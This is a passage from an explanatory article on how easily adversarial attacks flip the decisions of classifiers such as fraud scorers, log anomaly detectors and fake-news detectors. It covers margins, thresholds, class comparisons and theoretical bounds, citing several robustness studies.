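Records at the same distance can also differ in how hard the flip is to find. Of the five possible single changes to each payment, one gets (far, new, web) through and three get (far, known, web) through. An attacker who sees only labels and tries changes in random order needs an average of three attempts for the first payment and 1.5 for the second.

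### What makes a record easy to flip

A record is easy to flip when its margin is small compared with the score changes available from that record. The most obvious cause is a thin margin. The three flagged payments with 4 points have margins of 0.5, so any change that removes a point gets them through. But records with the same margin can differ in how easily they flip. The payments (home, known, web) and (near, known, app) both have 1 point and pass with a margin of 2.5. Changing the country to far adds 3 points to the first and flags it. The same change adds only 2 points to the second, because near already counts for one, so that payment still passes.

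Tests on DeepLog give some evidence about margins. Orsini and colleagues attacked it in a tolerant mode, which accepts the true log entry if it is among the nine best guesses, and in a strict mode, which accepts it only if it is the first guess. On the server logs, their bandit search lowered accuracy to 36% in the tolerant mode and 10% in the strict mode. On logs from an intrusion prevention product, accuracy fell below 1% in both modes, so the extra room for error didn't help there.

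A second candidate is reliance on one field. The payment (far, new, web) passes only if its country changes to home, so verifying the country protects it. The payment (far, new, app) passes if either its country changes to home or its device changes, so it stays exposed even when the country is verified.

Using more fields makes a classifier harder to evade only if it combines them in the right way. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) analyses rules that give a positive label only when every condition on a list holds. If such a rule has ten yes-or-no conditions, breaking any one of them removes the positive label, so every positive record can be flipped with one change. A negative record needs one change for each unmet condition, which is about five on average if all combinations are equally likely. Negative records are therefore about five times as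 far from the boundary as positive ones on average, regardless of the training data or the margins.

A defender can make evasion harder by having a filter flag a record when any one of ten warning signs is present, because an attacker then has to remove them all. If the filter requires all ten, he has to remove only one. DeepLog similarly flags a session if any stretch of ten log entries looks abnormal. An intruder therefore has to disguise every suspicious stretch, but a single odd stretch in a harmless session causes a false alarm.

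Fields with many possible values give an attacker more chances to flip a record. If each replacement had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker could flip 0.1% of records by changing a yes-or-no field and 67% by changing a field with 1,103 values. Real replacements resemble one another, so the true effect is probably smaller. The number of options also varies between records. In the health data of Bao and colleagues, a patient has between 4 and 200 visits, and an attacker can delete only codes that are present. If patients in one class tend to have longer histories, that class may look more exposed for this reason alone.

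Rare categories can be a problem because the classifier has seen too few examples of each to estimate its effect well. Suppose a field has 100 rare values that have no real effect, and the classifier's estimates of their effects have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. A customer who happens to use one of these values will usually get an error of about a point, but an attacker can choose the most favourable of the 100, which will be off by about 2.5 points on average. A tester can check for this by counting how many successful attacks use rare values, then merging those values into a single "other" category and attacking again.

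Having few training examples should matter for similar reasons, but the evidence is mixed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested models pretrained on many artificial tables. These models need no further training for a new task, because they take a set of labelled records, called the context, as input alongside the record to be classified. Increasing the context from 1,000 to 10,000 records made one model, TabPFNv2, slightly more robust on web addresses and intensive-care patients, but much less robust on loans. Djilani and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the context is a small sample of the more than one million loan records. The experiment enlarged every class at once, so it doesn't show what happens when only one class has few examples.

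### Thresholds for rare classes

A classifier can achieve high accuracy while seldom predicting a rare class, so its owner may lower the score needed to predict that class. This changes every record's margin, as the payment classifier shows. Suppose again that the eight payments with 4 or more points are fraudulent and the other ten are legitimate.

| Flag at | Frauds flagged | Still flagged after the best single change | Share of flagged frauds that flip | Legitimate combinations flagged |
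|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 of 8 | 0 | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 points | 8 of 8 | 1 | 88% | 0 of 10 |
| 3 points | 8 of 8 | 3 | 63% | 4 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 points to 3 catches no additional fraud in ordinary use, so a bank that tests only without an attacker would see just the extra false alarms. Under attack, the lower threshold keeps three frauds flagged instead of one. A high threshold misses some frauds and leaves those it does catch close to the threshold.

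The tester has to use the threshold the classifier uses in practice. Suppose a bank flags any payment with a fraud probability above 0.2. An attack program that assumes a threshold of 0.5 will stop when it has lowered a payment's score from 0.6 to 0.45 and record a success, although the bank would still flag the payment. The program therefore overstates the success rate for fraud. It understates the rate for legitimate payments, because it keeps searching for a score of 0.5 when anything above 0.2 would be enough.

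### Comparing two classes

A comparison between classes should count only the records that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. If an attack cuts accuracy from 60% to 10% on one class and from 95% to 30% on another, it has flipped 83% of those records in the first class and 68% in the second. The first class is easier to flip, even though its accuracy fell by 50 percentage points and the second's fell by 65.

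The share of correctly classified records that an attack flips should be read alongside the model's original accuracy. Djilani and colleagues tested STG, a neural network that learns to ignore some of its input features, on loans that borrowers failed to repay. It recognised 66.0% of these loans before the attack and 52.6% after it. After adversarial training, it recognised 16.7% before the attack and 13.4% after it. The attack flipped about 20% of the loans that each version had got right, although the adversarially trained version is nearly useless for finding bad loans.

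Accuracy on the other class matters too, because a classifier that labelled every loan bad would classify all the unpaid ones correctly under any attack.

A tester can find out why two classes differ by comparing records with equal margins. The table compares such records for the payment classifier at its usual threshold of 4 points.

| Margin | Flagged payments that one change flips | Unflagged payments that one change flips |
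|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 3.5 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| **All** | **7 of 8** | **8 of 10** |

At equal margins, the classes behave alike except for one payment, (near, known, app). Matching records by margin removes the effect of margins, so it helps explain why classes differ. An unmatched comparison is better for finding only which class is easier to attack, since a thin margin is a real weakness. Margins are hard to match across classifiers because each classifier has its own scale.

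Comparing classes at a single budget can give the wrong ranking. Suppose half the records in class A have a distance of 1 and the other half 6, while every record in class B has a distance of 3. An attacker who can make one change flips half of A and none of B, but one who can make three changes flips half of A and all of B. Plotting the success rate against the budget shows both results. It also shows when the budget is so large that every record flips, as happens to both classes of payment at a budget of 2.

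The attack budget should be comparable for both classes. Orsini and colleagues let their attack change 10% of the words in a political statement, which allows two changes in a statement of 20 words and four in one of 40. If false statements tended to be longer, the attack could change more words in them. Each class also needs the same search time limit and enough records to estimate its flip rate. If an attack flips 12 of 20 records from a rare class, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%.

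### Class results for news and logs

Published success rates often pool the classes. Bao and colleagues report that their attack, FEAT, flipped 92% of network reports with up to five changes, but that figure covers all three threat levels. If urgent reports made up 8% of the data or less, the attack could have failed on every one of them.

Orsini and colleagues publish accuracy and false-alarm rates, from which one can estimate accuracy for each class. One of their data sets contains 369 fake and 409 real news articles, so 47% are fake. After a greedy attack that could paraphrase up to 35% of an article's sentences, one detector had an accuracy of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 48%, so it still classified 52% of the real articles correctly. These contributed 0.53 × 0.52, or about 27 of the 43 percentage points of accuracy. Fake articles contributed the other 16, so the detector still caught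 about 33% of them. It had caught 85% before the attack, so the attack flipped about 61% of the fake articles that the detector had originally caught.

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for four detectors. Word2vec and BERT are two ways of turning text into numbers, and the MLP is a plain neural network.

| Detector | Fake articles flipped | Real articles flipped |
|---|---|---|
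| Word2vec with MLP | 50% | 31% |
| Word2vec with LSTM | 61% | 40% |
| BERT with MLP | 85% | 84% |
| BERT with LSTM | 60% | 81% |

Fake articles were easier to flip with word2vec, while real articles were easier to flip with BERT and the LSTM. The articles and the attack were the same, so the difference must come from the detectors. One detector's results are therefore not enough to conclude that fake news is the more exposed class.

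The calculation assumes that the 157 test articles contain the same mix of fake and real articles as the whole data set. That gives about 75 fake articles, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be. Only the first column matters to someone spreading fake news. In that column, BERT with the LSTM did about as well as word2vec with the LSTM, although its overall accuracy after the attack was much lower (24% against 43%).

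The results for whole DeepLog sessions are given separately for each class, but at an attack budget that flips nearly every session. Before the attack, DeepLog in the tolerant mode caught 55% of abnormal sessions and raised false alarms on 0.13% of normal ones. The attack altered up to five entries in each of 30% of the ten-entry stretches. With greedy search, DeepLog caught no abnormal sessions and flagged every normal one. With the weaker bandit search, it caught 2.6% of abnormal sessions and flagged 94% of normal ones. Among sessions DeepLog had judged correctly before the attack, the bandit search therefore flipped about 95% of the abnormal ones and 94% of the normal ones.

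Normal sessions should flip first as the budget grows, since one odd stretch is enough for a false alarm. These results can't confirm this because the attack could alter 27 of the roughly 90 stretches in a session of 100 entries. Testing the same sessions with one altered stretch, then two, would show whether the classes differ.

### Class results for loans, web addresses and patients

Djilani and colleagues attacked only the positive class in each of three data sets: loans that borrowers did not repay, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients who died. They write that the attacker wants a positive label, but their measure counts positive records whose predicted label changes to negative. A real attacker would want that change for loans and phishing. It is less clear who would gain from hiding a patient's risk of death, so that result is better read as a stress test.

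Their strongest attack follows gradients and, if that fails, tries a genetic search, which combines and alters promising candidates over many rounds. The attack follows rules that keep records valid, such as that a host name can't be longer than the full address. The table gives the share of correctly recognised positive records that the attack flipped, calculated from the published rates before and after the attack. XGBoost and random forests are both collections of decision trees.

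| Classifier | Unpaid loans (20% of records) | Phishing addresses (50%) | Patients who died (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85% | 74% | 56% |
| TabICL | 83% | 79% | 60% |
| XGBoost | 85% | 83% | 56% |
| Random forest | 57% | 50% | 78% |
| STG | 20% | 39% | 18% |

The rarest class in the table, patients who died (last column), was the least exposed for seven of the nine classifiers in the study, so rare classes aren't always easier to flip. The table shows that differences between data sets and classifiers can easily outweigh any effect of rarity, but it doesn't show that rarity protects a class. The data sets have different fields and rules, and many of the fields are numerical. The attack also limited total distance instead of the number of changed fields, so an equal limit need not mean an equal effort.

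The random forest is an exception. On the patient data it recognised only 49% of deaths before the attack, while the other classifiers recognised between 71% and 80%, and the attack then flipped 78% of those it had recognised. On the phishing data, where the classes are balanced, it recognised 96% and was among the more robust classifiers. A threshold set too high for the rare class could explain this, since half the deaths would fall below it and many others just above. But TabNet, another neural network, recognised 80% of deaths and the attack flipped 93% of those, so a classifier can recognise a rare class well and still be easy to attack.

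The phishing figures in the table, which come from 100 rounds of genetic search, probably understate the exposure. For both TabPFNv2 and TabICL, the share of phishing addresses still recognised after the attack more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. On loans, extra rounds made no meaningful difference. Part of the gap between the phishing and loan columns may therefore be due to stopping the phishing search too early.

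None of these results compares two classes within one data set, because the study did not attack the negative records. Someone with access to the models could separate the effect of class from the effect of the data by repeating the attack on repaid loans, legitimate addresses and surviving patients.

### How close records lie to an error

Diochnos and colleagues prove that some exposure is unavoidable when a record has many independent fields. They consider records with *n* yes-or-no fields, where every combination is equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of these records, at least 99% of all records are within 3.04√*n* field changes of a misclassified one. For 100 fields, that is 30 changes. The result holds for any classifier and any way of assigning the true labels.

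They start from a theorem about which sets of records have the fewest neighbours. A shorter derivation gives the same number and also covers independent fields with more than two values. Let *D*(*x*) be the number of changes needed to get from *x* to the nearest record that the classifier gets wrong. Changing one field changes *D* by at most 1. For any such function, a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality limits how often it strays from its average *m*:

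Pr[*D* ≤ *m* − *t*] ≤ *e*^(−2*t*²/*n*), and Pr[*D* ≥ *m* + *t*] ≤ *e*^(−2*t*²/*n*).

The records that the classifier gets wrong have *D* = 0, which is *m* below the average, and they make up 1% of the total. The first inequality with *t* = *m* therefore gives 0.01 ≤ *e*^(−2*m*²/*n*), so

*m* ≤ √(*n* ln(100)/2) ≈ 1.52√*n*.

With *n* = 100 fields, the average distance is at most 1.52√*n* = 15.2. By the second inequality, at most 1% of records have distances 15.2 or more above the average. So at least 99% of records have distances below 3.04√*n* = 30.4, which means at most 30 changes, since distances are whole numbers.

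Errors take the most changes to reach when they are bunched together rather than scattered across the possible records. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when 38 or fewer of 100 fields are "yes", which happens for about 1% of random records. A typical record has 50 "yes" fields and needs 12 changes to cause an error. More than 99% of records have at most 62 and need no more than 24 changes. That limit of 24 is close to the sharper figure of 2.34√*n* that Diochnos and colleagues obtain for large *n*, which gives 23.4 when *n* is 100.

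### Why reaching an error is different from evasion

In this argument, an attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the altered record's own true label wrong. An evasion attack instead keeps the original true label. A fraud is still a fraud after the fraudster changes his device, and he succeeds if the bank now passes it. Diochnos and colleagues show that the two definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original record and small changes never alter the true label. The second condition may well fail when 30 of 100 fields are changed.

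Their all-conditions rules show that the number of changes needed to flip a prediction can differ greatly from the number needed to cause an error. Suppose a record is truly positive when five conditions hold, but the classifier requires those five and 15 irrelevant ones. A random record is about ten changes from a positive prediction but only about 2.5 from an error, because once the five real conditions are met, the record is truly positive, and the classifier still calls it negative if any irrelevant condition is unmet. This kind of error doesn't help someone seeking an undeserved positive label, who still has to make about ten changes.

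The argument also implies little about rare classes. It allows 1% of records to lie further from an error than the limit, so if only 1% of payments are fraudulent, all the fraudulent ones could be among these exceptions. The errors nearest to a fraudulent payment might also be false alarms, which don't help a fraudster.

The argument also does not explain why the attacks in Bao and colleagues' experiments need so few changes. The next table applies the derivation to their data, using each classifier's own error rate, and gives the number of changes within which the derivation guarantees that the same share of records can reach an error.

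| Data | Fields | Error rate | Flipped by FEAT | Limit from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reports | 20 | 8% | 92% with 5 changes | 10 changes |
| Malware signatures | 5,000 | 6% | 91% with 14 changes | 161 changes |
| Health records | 826,000 | 6.8% | 94% with 6 changes | 2,131 changes |

Real fields are not independent, so the limits are only a guide to scale. The limit is about twice the number of changes the attack needed for network reports, more than ten times the number for malware, and more than 350 times the number for health records. The limit grows with the square root of the number of fields, but the attack on 826,000 fields needed about as many changes as the attack on 20. The malware and health-record classifiers are therefore far easier to evade than they have to be under this argument, which does not rule out a better malware classifier that withstands 14 changes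 on most programs.
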